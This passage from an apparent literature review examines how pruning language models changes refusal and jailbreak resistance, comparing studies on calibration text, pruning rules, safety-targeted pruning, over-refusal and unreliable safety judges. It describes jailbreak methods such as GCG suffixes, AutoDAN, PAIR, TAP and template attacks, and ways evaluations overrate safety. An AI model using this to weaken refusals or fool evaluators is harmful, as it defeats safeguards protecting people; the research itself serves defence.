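*Think Before You Prune* (2025) tested reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering. Calibrating on text the model generated itself improved results by 30.9 to 47.7% over calibrating on C4. *A Free Lunch in LLM Compression* (2025), which also readjusts the weights after pruning, found that calibrating on programming text instead of C4 raised a programming score by 60%, while the relative performance of the pruning rules stayed the same. A better calibration text can therefore improve a pruned model a lot without making a poor pruning rule competitive.

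In *Pruning Weights but Not Truth*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2025) made the closest attempt to protect something like honesty. They wanted pruned models to keep the internal signals that separate true statements from false ones, so they added questions and answers about common misconceptions to the usual C4 calibration text. They also changed how much to prune each layer, which makes it hard to isolate what the added text contributed. A similar mixture of web text and refusals might preserve refusal with less damage than refusals alone.

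### Does repairing the remaining weights help?

SparseGPT uses the calibration text both to choose which weights to remove and to adjust the weights it keeps. Xu and colleagues suggest that this second use explains why SparseGPT was more sensitive to the text than Wanda. At 60% sparsity, average retention for Llama-3.1-8B differed by 18.8 points between the best and worst texts with SparseGPT and by 4.4 with Wanda. But Wanda can also be sensitive to the text. For Qwen2.5-7B, replacing C4 with the balanced mixture gained 13.9 points with Wanda and 23.9 with SparseGPT.

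The repair works well only if harmful requests activate the features in the same combinations as the calibration text. Suppose that, in ordinary text, feature 1 is always a quarter of feature 3. SparseGPT can then remove the weight 0.9 on feature 1 and add 0.9 / 4 = 0.225 to the weight on feature 3, which cancels that error exactly. Now take a harmful request in which feature 1 is 2 and feature 3 is 1. The two features originally contributed

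0.9 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 = 2.1

and after the repair they contribute

0.525 × 1 = 0.525

The removed weight carried 1.8 of the signal, and the repair restores only 0.225, or one eighth. SparseGPT might therefore preserve ordinary abilities better than Wanda while doing much less to preserve refusal.

The safety results fit this only loosely. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, SparseGPT led to a lower rate of harmful answers than Wanda in 11 of the 14 comparisons at 50% and 2:4 sparsity. But in von Rad and colleagues' misuse test, the better rule depended on the model. SparseGPT preserved more refusals in Llama-3.1-8B, by 2.2 points at 50% sparsity and 8.8 at 2:4, while Wanda preserved more in Qwen2.5-7B, by 3.9 points at 50% and 4.4 at 2:4. SparseGPT is probably a little safer on average under heavy pruning, but that average is not a reliable guide to any particular model.

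Neither study calibrated SparseGPT on refusals and then tested safety. SparseGPT is usually more sensitive than Wanda to the calibration text, so calibrating it on refusals could protect refusal better than it did with Wanda. It could also overfit the model to the wording of those refusals.

### Could these choices explain the conflict?

The pruning rule can't explain the main disagreement, because Hasan et al. and Egashira et al. both used Wanda. The choice of rule also made no detectable difference in Egashira et al.'s tests at 20% sparsity.

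Calibration text is also unlikely to explain the difference in results. Hasan and colleagues probably used C4, and Egashira and colleagues used Wikipedia articles. Neither source is likely to contain many refusals. Xu and colleagues compared C4 with Wikipedia text and found that Llama-3.1-8B, pruned to 60% sparsity with Wanda, retained 34.0% of its ability with one and 34.9% with the other. With SparseGPT at 30% sparsity, the figures were 93.3% and 93.5%. These are capability scores, and programming scores did differ between the two texts, so the choice of text could still affect refusal. But it would be surprising if switching between two kinds of ordinary prose turned a loss of resistance into a gain.

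In Chhabra and Khalili's experiment, calibrating Wanda on text chosen to favour refusal never made a model detectably safer than its dense version. The best result was for Llama-2, where the pruned model had no failures in 500 sampled answers and the dense model had three. That difference could easily be chance. Hasan and colleagues reported an improvement without refusal calibration. Unless it was luck, their gain must have come from something else, such as the lower sparsity, the restriction to attention layers or the choice of jailbreaks.

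The pruning rule and the calibration text help explain why studies of heavy pruning disagree about how much harm it does. For one model at one sparsity, the suffix attack succeeded on 13, 24 or 35 prompts out of 100, depending only on these two choices. Hasan and colleagues tested a single rule and apparently a single text, so their 8.5-point gain may also be specific to that combination. Changing only the text shifted Llama-2's result in the suffix test by 11 points, but that was with 50% of the weights in all linear layers pruned. The text probably has far less influence when only 20% of the attention weights are pruned.

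## Can weights be chosen so that removing them raises or lowers resistance?

If some weights mainly support refusal and others mainly support harmful compliance, a general pruning rule such as Wanda, which removes the lowest-scoring weights, could make a model easier or harder to jailbreak depending on which weights score lowest. Several teams have tested this idea by deliberately choosing which weights to remove.

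In *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, Si, Li and colleagues (2026) pruned models to make them safer rather than to save compute. The title alludes to the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a large network contains small subnetworks that can do much of what the full network does. The researchers suppose that safety-trained models still contain subnetworks that produce harmful answers, and they try to remove those subnetworks.

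### Scoring weights for their part in unsafe answers

The team first puts many prompts to the model and collects answers of up to 50 tokens. Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier from Meta, helps to sort the answers into safe and unsafe, and the team picks 32 varied examples of each. It then computes a Wanda score for every weight on the unsafe answers and another on the safe ones, ignoring the prompts. The final score is a ratio:

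unsafe score / (safe score + ε)

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. The method removes the weights with the highest ratios, whereas ordinary Wanda removes those with the lowest scores.

Both scores include the weight's size, |Wᵢⱼ|, so it almost cancels out of their ratio. The ratio then depends almost entirely on the input feature's norm on unsafe answers divided by its norm on safe answers, which is the same for every weight on that feature. If the code follows the published formula, the method removes nearly all the weights attached to a few features, which makes it closer to structured pruning than ordinary Wanda is.

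Suppose the input norms for the earlier row of four weights are 1, 1, 4 and 10 on safe answers, and 1, 1, 4 and 20 on unsafe answers. The ratios of unsafe to safe norms are 1, 1, 1 and 2, so the method removes the fourth weight, 0.2, first. Wanda calibrated on the safe answers would remove that weight last.

### One-pass, greedy and beam pruning

The one-pass version removes 3% of the weights uniformly across the model's weight matrices. The greedy version finds the matrix whose top weights have the highest total score, removes 10% of that matrix's weights, and repeats until it has removed at least 3% of the model's parameters.

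The beam version explores several pruning sequences at once. After each step it keeps the five candidates that best preserve safe answers while making unsafe ones less likely. (The published formula for this comparison has its sign reversed, presumably by mistake.)

The final models may have lost less than 3%. In Mistral-7B, beam search pruned 27 components: 18 attention output matrices and nine matrices in the second MLP layer. Removing 10% of each gives

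0.1 × (18 × 16.8 million + 9 × 58.7 million) ≈ 83 million weights

That is about 1.2% of the model's linear weights. The team chose its final model from several candidates, so it may have picked one from before the 3% mark. Or the search may have pruned some components more than once.

### Unsafe answers fell in every model

Si and colleagues tested direct harmful requests from HarmBench, sampling three answers per prompt. They counted an answer as unsafe if Llama Guard flagged it and it contained no refusal phrase. They measured over-refusal on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and another language model rated general usefulness from 1 to 10. The table shows the beam results, with unsafe answers and over-refusal in percent.

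| Model | Unsafe, dense | Unsafe, pruned | Over-refusal, dense | Over-refusal, pruned | Utility, dense | Utility, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 22.8 | 1.17 | 22.7 | 46.0 | 8.07 | 7.13 |
| Mistral-7B, 8-bit | 20.7 | 3.83 | 21.0 | 41.0 | 8.13 | 7.13 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 24.2 | 4.33 | 17.7 | 25.3 | 8.78 | 7.67 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.8 | 3.83 | 16.3 | 24.3 | 8.90 | 8.06 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 8.00 | 0.67 | 40.2 | 43.0 | 7.40 | 6.97 |
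| Gemma-7B | 5.67 | 1.00 | 42.5 | 65.0 | 7.35 | 6.48 |
| Llama-3-8B | 20.2 | 3.67 | 43.0 | 24.3 | 8.61 | 7.13 |

The Llama-3 model is a version whose safety training had already suffered from further fine-tuning.

For Mistral-7B, the number of unsafe answers fell from 137 to 7, far too large a drop to be chance. The classifier is a bigger concern than chance, because it helped select the examples for pruning and also scored the results. Meta's figures show that it catches only 69% of unsafe answers, so the true rates are probably higher than measured, both before and after pruning.

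The greedy version did almost as well on Mistral-7B, with 1.67% unsafe answers and a utility of 6.96. One-pass pruning left 11.2% unsafe and cut utility to 2.70, so some of its apparent safety may just be incoherence. Removing 3% of the weights this way did far more damage than Wanda usually does when it removes 20%. Ordinary answers may also depend on a weight with a high ratio.

Si and colleagues describe the utility loss as minimal, which is generous for a drop of 0.4 to 1.5 points on a ten-point scale.

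### How much of the gain is over-refusal?

Mistral-7B's refusal rate on harmful requests rose from 55.7% to 93.2%, but its refusal rate on harmless ones doubled. A simple calculation gives a rough idea of how much of the gain came from refusing more readily. Suppose the model gives each prompt a harmfulness score and refuses above some threshold, and that the scores of harmful and harmless prompts follow normal distributions with equal spread. Before pruning, the two averages are

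Φ⁻¹(0.557) − Φ⁻¹(0.227) ≈ 0.89

standard deviations apart, where Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the normal curve. If the model only lowered its threshold until it refused 46% of harmless prompts, it would refuse

Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.460) + 0.89) ≈ 79%

of harmful ones. More readiness to refuse would therefore account for about 23 of the 37.5 points. The other 15 or so would come from telling harmful and harmless requests apart better. The split depends on the assumed distributions, but over-refusal probably paid for more than half of the gain in this model.

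The trade-off was much better for Mistral-Nemo, where unsafe answers fell by 20 points and over-refusal rose by less than eight. It was poor for Gemma-7B, where unsafe answers fell by 4.7 points and over-refusal rose by 22.5. In Llama-3-8B both rates fell, so over-refusal doesn't always rise, though this is only one model, and its safety training had been damaged.

### Jailbreaks and preference training

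The pruned models also resisted jailbreaks better. These are Mistral-7B's attack success rates in percent.

| Attack | Dense | Beam-pruned |
|---|---|---|
| GCG (searches for a suffix) | 53.2 | 17.5 |
| AutoDAN (mutates jailbreak prompts) | 45.7 | 0.67 |
| PAIR (a language model rewrites the request) | 54.0 | 21.8 |
| TAP (explores a tree of rewrites) | 51.2 | 13.5 |

All four attacks also became less successful on the Qwen, Gemma and Llama models, although PAIR still succeeded 43% of the time on Llama-3-8B. The setup lists the original Mistral-7B as the target, so the team may have reused attacks found on the dense model, as Chhabra and Khalili did. That would understate the remaining risk.

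For comparison, the team trained Mistral-7B with direct preference optimization, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers. Unsafe answers fell from 22.8% to 17.0%, over-refusal rose by one point, and utility fell by 0.12. Safety improved much less than with pruning, though the side effects were also much smaller. The training run was light, with one pass through the data and updates only to a small set of added weights, so this is weak evidence that pruning beats preference training in general.

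Pruning did need less hardware. The greedy version took 455 seconds and 18 gigabytes of graphics memory, while preference training needed 36 gigabytes.

### Are safety-relevant weights few and separable?

Wei and colleagues found in 2024 that about 3% of the parameters in Llama-2 Chat matter greatly for refusal and little for general ability, though removing weights at random also damaged safety. In principle, a pruned model could lose much of its refusal and still pass ordinary capability tests. Egashira and colleagues' results suggest that Wanda doesn't usually have this effect, since refusal and capability declined together.

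Wei and colleagues also tried removing the weights that matter least for refusal. This made Llama-2-7B Chat more resistant to attacks that alter the sampling settings, an improvement they show in a plot and call marginal. Results with adversarial suffixes varied more, perhaps because suffixes found on the dense model don't always transfer to a pruned one. One of Wei and colleagues' two scoring methods is essentially Wanda calibrated on refusals. Wanda calibrated this way made neither of Chhabra and Khalili's models detectably safer at 50% sparsity.

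Newer work supports the claim that small sets of weights can have large effects on safety. Orgad and colleagues removed at most about 0.001% of the weights, choosing those that supported harmful answers but not ordinary ones. Removing the same share at random had made no detectable difference. Under a GCG attack run against the pruned model itself, Llama-3.1-8B's average harmfulness fell from 0.281 to 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. With translated requests in the AIM template, which accounted for much of the gain in Hasan and colleagues' experiment, it fell from 0.238 to 0.001.

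The protection was incomplete. When 16 invented examples of compliance came before the request, the pruned Llama model scored 0.245, slightly worse than the dense model's 0.218. The pruned model also refused 70.1% of harmless questions about financial advice, up from 2.3%.

Over-refusal doesn't explain the whole effect, because harmful answers still fell sharply in Llama and Qwen after the team disabled refusal. When each reply began with a prewritten compliant opening, pruning reduced Mistral's harmfulness by 90.4%, but by only 39.7% once refusal was also disabled. (Both figures allow a loss of up to ten points in factual accuracy.) Pruning therefore seems to work in Mistral largely by making the model refuse more, which fits the rise in refusals that Si and colleagues saw in an earlier version of the same model.

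*SafeSeek* (2026) also concludes that the components behind safety behaviour are sparse and largely separate from general ability. Some methods already depend on this. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a literature review, describes attempts to carry refusal over to other languages by editing a small subset of weights.

It is more doubtful that there is one fixed set of safety weights. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, repeated the search with ten collections of harmful requests and measured what share of the weights found in at least one search appeared in all ten. With two ways of scoring individual weights, the share ranged from 28 to 72% across four chat models. It fell to between 15 and 37% after they excluded weights that also mattered for ordinary requests.

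Ten small random sets would share almost no weights, so these searches find a common core. But much of each set depends on the requests used to find it, and Li, Su and colleagues conclude that current methods don't identify a stable safety region. They compared which weights the searches found but didn't test whether removing different sets would have the same effect on refusal.

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for separate directions of weight change rather than individual weights. They identified the directions in which safety training had moved the weights of five Llama and Qwen models, then fine-tuned the models on either mathematics or harmful answers. Keeping only the fine-tuning changes along those directions improved mathematics more than keeping changes along random directions, but it also made harmful training more effective.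 Removing the changes along the safety-training directions reduced both mathematical ability and the effect of harmful training. These directions seem to matter for learning in general rather than specifically for safety.

This doesn't directly contradict the pruning results, since a few weights could be critical even if no broad direction is specific to safety. On balance, there is good evidence that small sets of weights can strongly affect refusal or harmful compliance, but weaker evidence that these sets are cleanly separate from the rest of the model. The over-refusal in both pruning studies counts against that separation.

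### Pruning for safety and pruning for efficiency

Hasan and colleagues used ordinary Wanda to prune 20% of the attention weights in Mistral-7B Instruct v0.2. This removed about 3.8% of the model's linear weights and barely changed its resistance to jailbreaks. Si and colleagues pruned the same model with a method aimed at safety. They removed a similar or smaller share of weights and cut the rate of unsafe responses by 95%. The two studies used different prompts and judges, but those differences are probably too small to explain the gap, so the choice of weights matters more here than the number removed.

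Attention matrices made up two thirds of the components that Si and colleagues pruned, but they are smaller than the MLP matrices, so by the earlier calculation nearly two thirds of the weights removed were in MLP layers. This weakens the link to the result of Hasan and colleagues, who did best by pruning only attention layers. The safety-aimed method can also remove weights that Wanda would keep, if those weights are much more active in unsafe answers than in safe ones.

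Pruning can therefore strengthen resistance when someone selects the weights for that purpose, though it usually makes the model somewhat less useful and more likely to refuse harmless requests. This doesn't show that pruning for efficiency has the same effect. Wanda might have happened to remove more weights that support compliance than weights that support refusal in Llama-2 Chat, but nobody seems to have checked.

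## How much of the disagreement comes from how safety is measured?

A pruned model can give fewer harmful answers because it refuses more requests, or because it can no longer write coherent answers. Some safety tests score both as an improvement. The clearest case is magnitude pruning at 50% sparsity. Egashira and colleagues left this setting out of their main experiments because it damaged even untampered models too badly, but they published the scores for five models under it. All figures are percentages.

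| Model | Harmful answers, dense | Magnitude 50% | Wanda 50% | Capability, dense | Magnitude 50% | Wanda 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.7 | 5.7 | 22.0 | 71.2 | 24.6 | 57.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.3 | 4.7 | 16.3 | 67.3 | 22.5 | 44.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 43.7 | 33.3 | 53.3 | 58.2 | 42.6 | 47.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.0 | 0.3 | 1.7 | 70.3 | 56.6 | 62.3 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 3.0 | 4.0 | 3.7 | 63.3 | 40.7 | 51.5 |

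The rate of harmful answers fell in Qwen, Llama and Mistral after magnitude pruning. Judged by this rate alone, magnitude pruning would be safer than not pruning for all three models, and much safer than Wanda. For Qwen and Llama, the drops are only six and eight answers out of 300, which could be chance, but the gaps between magnitude pruning and Wanda are 49 and 35 answers, which are far too large to be chance.

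Few people would want to use these two models, though. Qwen's scores in programming and mathematics dropped from 68.9% and 80.1% to zero. Its score on HellaSwag, the test of everyday situations, fell from 80.5% to 37.3%, and guessing would give 25%. Llama's scores collapsed similarly.

Egashira and colleagues' judge counts a string of disconnected words as safe, just as it would a refusal, because the string contains no explicitly prohibited content. Llama also showed no sign of having become more cautious. It refused 0.1% of ordinary questions after magnitude pruning, down from 0.5%.

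However, low capability doesn't always hide harm. Pruning Llama with Wanda in the 2:4 pattern left its average capability at 22.1%, almost the same as after magnitude pruning, but 29.3% of its answers were harmful. The Wanda version scored higher than the magnitude-pruned one on HellaSwag (47.7% against 36.1%) and much lower on academic subjects (26.8% against 42.1%). Perhaps fluency matters more than accuracy in whether the judge calls an answer harmful.

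Broken text is a less convincing explanation for Mistral. It gave 31 fewer harmful answers, a drop of about 2.6 standard errors and the only clear fall of the three. But it was also the least damaged of the three, and its HellaSwag score of 77.0% was almost the same as after Wanda pruning (77.4%), which had made the model more harmful. Mistral may have written weaker answers, since its mathematics score fell to 13.9%, or it may have refused more often. The published scores don't separate these possibilities.

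### Refusing less while scoring as safer

Suppose a model refuses a share r of harmful requests and produces harmful content in a share h of its other answers. A judge that checks only for refusals measures 1 − r, while one that checks for harmful content measures (1 − r) × h.

A dense model might refuse 90 of 100 requests and give harmful content in eight of the other ten answers. After heavy pruning, it might refuse only 60, but most of its other 40 answers would be nonsense and only five would be harmful.

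Harmful content: 0.10 × 0.80 = 8% before, 0.40 × 0.125 = 5% after

Not refused: 10% before, 40% after

Pruning made the model slightly safer by one measure but four times as easy to attack by the other. The harmful-content rate falls whenever h shrinks by a larger factor than 1 − r grows.

Differences in scoring may explain part of the disagreement about magnitude pruning. Chhabra and Khalili checked responses against a list of refusal phrases and found that pruning raised the attack success rate of Llama-2 Chat from 16% to 60% on direct requests. Egashira and colleagues scored responses for harmful content and found that pruning to the same sparsity lowered the rate in three of five models. The models and prompt format also differed, so scoring may not explain the whole reversal, but it would produce a difference in this direction.

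The next table applies three published judging rules to four kinds of answer. "Incoherent text" means a reply such as "the lock the door and of key" to a request for help with a burglary.

| Answer | Hasan and colleagues' three classes | Li and colleagues' keyword list | Egashira and colleagues' harm score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain refusal | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Incoherent text | Unsafe | Unsafe | Safe |
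| Fluent but useless attempt | Unsafe | Unsafe | Depends on the content |
| Working instructions with a warning that they are "illegal" | Unsafe | Safe | Unsafe |

An incoherent reply with no refusal phrase falls into Hasan and colleagues' "Incomplete" class, but it counts as a successful attack when replies are checked only against a list of refusal keywords.

Keyword lists can also misclassify harmful answers as refusals. Li and colleagues' list includes "illegal", "dangerous", "harmful" and "sorry", all of which can appear in a harmful answer. In an example from their quantization tests, a compressed model writes a phishing email that the dense model had refused to write. The list would correctly classify that email as an answer. If the email to the bank's customers had included "sorry for the inconvenience", the list would have classified it as a refusal.

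Compression may also change how a model words its refusals. In Kadadekar's quantization experiments, models that lost more refusals also tended to begin their remaining refusals in more varied ways (an absolute correlation of 0.78). A list of refusal phrases that works for the dense model could therefore miss some of the compressed model's refusals and overstate how much safety the model lost.

In Kadadekar's results, the drop in refusal seems to depend partly on how refusal is measured. For a 4-bit version of Llama-3.2-1B made with GPTQ, refusal fell by 68.2 percentage points on his direct measure, which appears to rely on matching phrases. The largest change he reports for any GPTQ model under a language-model judge is 51.4 points. Refusal fell sharply by either measure. But for a 3-bit version of the same model, refusal fell by 13.6 points on the direct measure, while no model at that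 setting changed by more than 8.2 points under the judge. Kadadekar treats a loss of ten points as dangerous, so the 3-bit version crosses his threshold on the direct measure but not under the judge.

Changing the language-model judge made less difference. Claude Sonnet 4 relabelled 11,470 answers and agreed with the original judge, Gemma 3, on 89.9% of them. He had flagged ten compressed models for losing refusals while keeping most of their quality, and all ten stayed in that category after the relabelling. He separately listed models whose quality and refusal both collapsed, which avoids mistaking a broken model for one that has specifically lost its safety training.

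### Could the judges explain the main conflict?

The difference in judges can't easily explain why Hasan and colleagues found that pruning improved safety while Egashira and colleagues found that it harmed safety. Hasan and colleagues' judge counted useless answers against the pruned models, and Egashira and colleagues' judge counted them in the models' favour, so each team's scoring weakened its own finding. If the teams had swapped judges, their results would probably have differed more.

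Differences in how the judges score answers could still help explain why Egashira and colleagues found no change at 20%. They count an answer as safe whether it scores 3 (engages with the request without giving clearly prohibited content) or 1 (declines). Hasan and colleagues would record a change from the first to the second as a new refusal. Their tasks included mild requests and many about misinformation, where such changes seem likely. A pruned model might therefore refuse more borderline requests without giving fewer seriously harmful answers.

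### When classifiers misread compressed models

In 2024, Xu and colleagues gave an early warning that broken text can receive low toxicity scores. In their tests, heavy magnitude pruning brought the scores of Llama-2 13B almost to zero. They used four pruning rules to bring Llama-2 and Tülu-2, a version of Llama-2 trained to follow instructions, to between 10% and 60% sparsity. They then gave the models openings likely to draw out toxic text and scored the continuations with OpenAI's moderation classifier.

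They also tested the models for stereotypes with multiple-choice questions, which require no fluent writing. On these, bias generally stayed the same or rose as pruning increased, with magnitude pruning again the exception. The same pruned models could therefore look safer when writing freely but no safer, or even less safe, on multiple-choice questions.

These experiments didn't test refusal, and the models are now old, but they suggest that perplexity is an easy check on safety scores. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text. At 30% sparsity and above, it was significantly higher than in the dense Llama-2 13B under all four rules. An improvement in a safety score is suspect if perplexity also rises steeply.

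Classifiers can also misclassify coherent text. Von Rad and colleagues labelled 200 answers by hand to check their two judges. GPT-4o matched the human labels on 97 of 100 answers, and a smaller classifier trained to detect harmful responses matched them on 91 of 100. They used the smaller classifier for both misuse requests and jailbreaks.

The 91% covers eight kinds of task, including privacy and truthfulness, and the classifier's accuracy varied widely among them. It was right on all 13 misuse answers but only eight of 13 jailbreak answers. With so few examples, its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 36% to 82% on jailbreaks, and as low as about 77% on misuse.

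One prompt asked for a list of harmful pranks in "leetspeak", a style that replaces letters with digits and symbols. The model refused in leetspeak, and the classifier mistakenly marked the refusal as harmful. A keyword list would probably have made the same mistake. The classifier also marked some harmful answers as safe when they lacked punctuation or came in JSON, a format for structured data.

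Von Rad and colleagues argue that such errors matter less when comparing models, because the same judge scores all of them. This holds only if pruning doesn't change the form of the answers. Pruning half of Llama-3.1-8B's weights with Wanda lowered its instruction-following score from 28.3% to 20.7%, so a pruned model might ignore the request for leetspeak and refuse in plain English. The classifier would then mark that refusal as safe but the dense model's leetspeak refusal as harmful, and measured resistance would rise even though both models refused.

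### Direct requests and jailbreak templates

The choice of prompts probably explains more of the disagreement than the choice of judge. Hasan and colleagues mainly used jailbreak templates, while Egashira's and Li's teams asked for harmful help directly.

A jailbreak template tests whether the model can be tricked as well as whether it refuses, so results can differ between templates and direct requests. At 30% sparsity, Llama-2 Chat refused direct requests about as often as before pruning but became much easier to jailbreak with two of the templates. A heavily pruned model might instead stop refusing direct requests but become unable to follow a complicated jailbreak.

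Direct requests are also better at detecting a loss of safety than a gain, because most dense models already refuse nearly all of them. Jailbreaks that work about half the time can show a change in either direction. Neither Egashira and colleagues nor Li and colleagues used jailbreak templates on ordinary pruned models, so their results at 20% sparsity can't rule out the kind of gain that Hasan and colleagues reported.

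The formatting around a direct request can affect the attack success rate as much as pruning does. In their 2024 work on safety-critical weights, Wei and colleagues gave Llama-2 Chat 100 AdvBench prompts with its system prompt and the usual chat markers, and the unpruned model's attack success rate was 0%. Chhabra and Khalili repeated this test without the system prompt or markers, and the rate for the unpruned 7-billion-weight model was 16%. That 16-point difference is larger than the 14.3-point rise that Egashira and colleagues found when they used Wanda to remove half of Qwen2.5-7B's weights.

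Averaging over templates is also a problem because an attacker can choose the most effective one. In the January results for seven templates, Llama-2 Chat's mean refusal rate rose from 67% before pruning to 74% at 20% sparsity. GAME, the most effective of the seven, succeeded on 69% of tasks before pruning, 73% at 20% sparsity and 90% at 30%. GAME's rise at 20% could be chance, but there is no sign that light pruning would have protected the model from someone who tried several templates and kept the best. GAME often drew vague answers, so a different template might be the most dangerous if answers were scored for harm.

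### Reusing an attack or running it again

Hasan et al. and Chhabra and Khalili both used GCG, but a suffix it finds for one model may not work on a model with different weights.

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) helps explain why. The researchers added one adversarial suffix to 128 harmful requests for a small Qwen chat model, and added random text of the same length as a control. They measured the model's activations along its refusal direction, the difference between its average activations on harmful and on harmless requests. Activation along this direction was high for harmful requests, with or without the random text, but the adversarial suffix reduced it to roughly the level of a harmless request.

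An adversarial suffix exploits the way one model represents harmful requests. Pruning can change that representation, so a suffix found on the original model may stop working even if a new search would break the pruned model just as easily.

Reusing old suffixes, as Chhabra and Khalili did, therefore tends to make pruned models look safer than they are. A lower success rate would have been poor evidence that pruning protects models, but the suffixes succeeded more often after pruning, so pruning probably did weaken the models' resistance.

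Hasan and colleagues ran GCG from scratch on each pruned model. This better tests what an attacker with the weights could do, but it is slow, and the results are noisy because a failed search might have succeeded with more steps or a different starting point. In such a small test, that noise could easily hide the effect of pruning.

Their jailbreak templates are fixed too, but this is less of a problem than it is for GCG suffixes. A GCG search fits a suffix closely to one model's weights, while a template uses ordinary written instructions that many models can follow. Pruning is therefore less likely to defeat a template just by changing the weights slightly.

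### The main studies side by side

No two of these studies differ in only one respect, so the fairest comparisons are usually within a study. For example, Egashira and colleagues compare magnitude pruning with Wanda at 50% sparsity on the same models, prompts and judge. In the table, "direct" means direct harmful requests, and the last column describes the change from the dense model.

| Study | Models | Layers pruned | Sparsity of those layers | Rule | Prompts | Judge | Result |
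|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hasan and colleagues | Llama-2 Chat, Vicuna and Mistral, 7B | Attention | 10–30% | Wanda | Jailbreak templates | Model judge; failed attempts count as unsafe | Llama-2 safer at 20%, less safe at 30%; Vicuna slightly safer; Mistral barely changed |
| Egashira and colleagues | Seven models, 7–32B | All linear | 20% | Magnitude, Wanda, SparseGPT | Direct | Harm score of 4 or 5 | No detectable change |
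| Egashira and colleagues | Seven models, 7–32B | All linear | 50% and 2:4 | Wanda, SparseGPT | Direct | Harm score of 4 or 5 | Three models clearly less safe at 50%; more harm with 2:4 |
| Egashira and colleagues | Five models, 7–9B | All linear | 50% | Magnitude | Direct | Harm score of 4 or 5 | Fewer harmful answers in three models, two of them badly broken |
| Li and colleagues | Six models, 1–8B | All linear except the last | 10% and 20% | Magnitude | Direct | Nine refusal keywords | Many individual changes, little net change |
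| Chhabra and Khalili | Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B | All linear | 50% | Wanda; magnitude for Llama-2 only | Direct; reused suffixes | Refusal phrases | Mostly less safe, especially with magnitude |
| Von Rad and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B | All linear | 50% and 2:4 | Wanda, SparseGPT | Direct; jailbreaks | Harm classifier | Fewer refusals of direct requests; jailbreak scores unreliable |
| Si and colleagues | Seven models, including Mistral-7B | Selected matrices | 10% per pruning step; about 3% of the model at most | Chosen to remove unsafe behaviour | Direct; automated jailbreaks | Harm classifier and refusal phrases | Safer, usually with more over-refusal |

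## Why could the same operation push resistance in both directions?

In Hasan and colleagues' experiment, Llama-2 Chat became harder to jailbreak with 20% of its attention weights pruned and easier with 30% pruned. The prompts and the judge stayed the same, so differences in measurement can't explain the reversal. Researchers have suggested that pruning could focus a model's attention on the harmful request, leave it unable to follow a jailbreak's instructions, or damage the mechanism behind refusal. The first two effects could raise measured resistance, while the third would lower it.

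### Does pruning focus attention on the harmful request?

Hasan and colleagues argue that light pruning acts as a regularizer, making a model less tuned to the quirks of its training data and better at handling unfamiliar inputs, such as jailbreak templates. They support this with measurements of attention and perplexity in Llama-2 Chat and with a linear regression exercise.

For each token, an attention head divides a total weight of one among that token and the ones before it. The entropy of these weights α, −Σ α log₂ α, measures how widely the head spreads them. Equal weights on four tokens give an entropy of 2 bits, while weights of 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05 give about 0.85 bits. Average entropy across all heads, layers and harmful prompts was lower in the pruned models than in the dense model, and it levelled off at 20% sparsity.

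Low entropy doesn't show which tokens receive the attention, so the team defined a second measure, IgnoreJailbreak:

attention from request tokens to request tokens / all attention from request tokens

IgnoreJailbreak is the average share of attention that tokens in the harmful request give to the request itself rather than to the jailbreak template, which makes up the rest of the prompt. If a request had two tokens that gave it 30% and 50% of their attention, IgnoreJailbreak would be 0.4. The metric rose with pruning and peaked at 20% sparsity, where jailbreak resistance also peaked.

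This is a correlation across four versions of one model, the dense original and three pruned ones. If two unrelated measures each peaked at random among the four, they would peak together one time in four. Entropy also fits the data less well than IgnoreJailbreak, because attention was still sharp at 30% sparsity, where resistance had fallen below the dense model's.

Another weakness of IgnoreJailbreak is that it measures only attention from the request's own tokens, but the model chooses the first word of its answer at the last token of the prompt. Tokens also can't attend to later text, so anything a template places after the request has no effect on the ratio.

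Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Attention Slipping*, measured attention at the last token instead. They ran GCG, the automated suffix attack, on four dense models and divided the attention on the harmful request by its level when the request stood alone. In Gemma-2-9B, the median ratio fell from about 0.8 at the start of the attack to about 0.3 at the end. The suffix stayed 60 tokens long throughout, so added length can't explain the drop. They found the same pattern with two other kinds of jailbreak.

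They then sharpened attention directly, by dividing the attention scores by a temperature below one before converting them to weights. Jailbreaks succeeded less often in all four models, and the quality of ordinary answers held up. This is much better evidence that sharper attention can increase resistance than a correlation would be, though it doesn't show that pruning works by sharpening attention.

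Sharpening can also move attention away from the request. Suppose the request has a score of 1 and the template a score of 2, so they get 27% and 73% of the attention. A temperature of 0.5 doubles both scores, and the request's share drops to 12%. Hu and colleagues suggest that this could still defeat a jailbreak, because the model's answer would no longer address the request. Hasan and colleagues' judge would count that irrelevant answer as a successful jailbreak, so the gain in resistance they report would have to come from attention concentrating on the request.

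One of the four models was Mistral-7B Instruct v0.2, whose resistance barely changed when Hasan and colleagues pruned it. Sharper attention can evidently protect that model, so either pruning didn't sharpen its attention enough or the explanation is wrong. Hasan and colleagues reported attention measurements only for Llama-2 Chat.

*Securing LLMs in the Wild* claims nearly the opposite, that pruning the attention matrices blurs attention and makes a model less sensitive to safety instructions earlier in a conversation. The paper bases this on previous work, and its own experiments cover quantization. Both claims could be true at different sparsities, but only Hasan and colleagues measured attention in a lightly pruned chat model.

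### Perplexity and linear regression

Hasan and colleagues also compared perplexity on plain harmful requests and on the same requests in jailbreak templates. When the dense model and the 20% pruned model had similar perplexity on a plain request, the pruned model had higher perplexity than the dense model on the jailbreak versions. They took this as a sign that the pruned model had become better at detecting artificial text.

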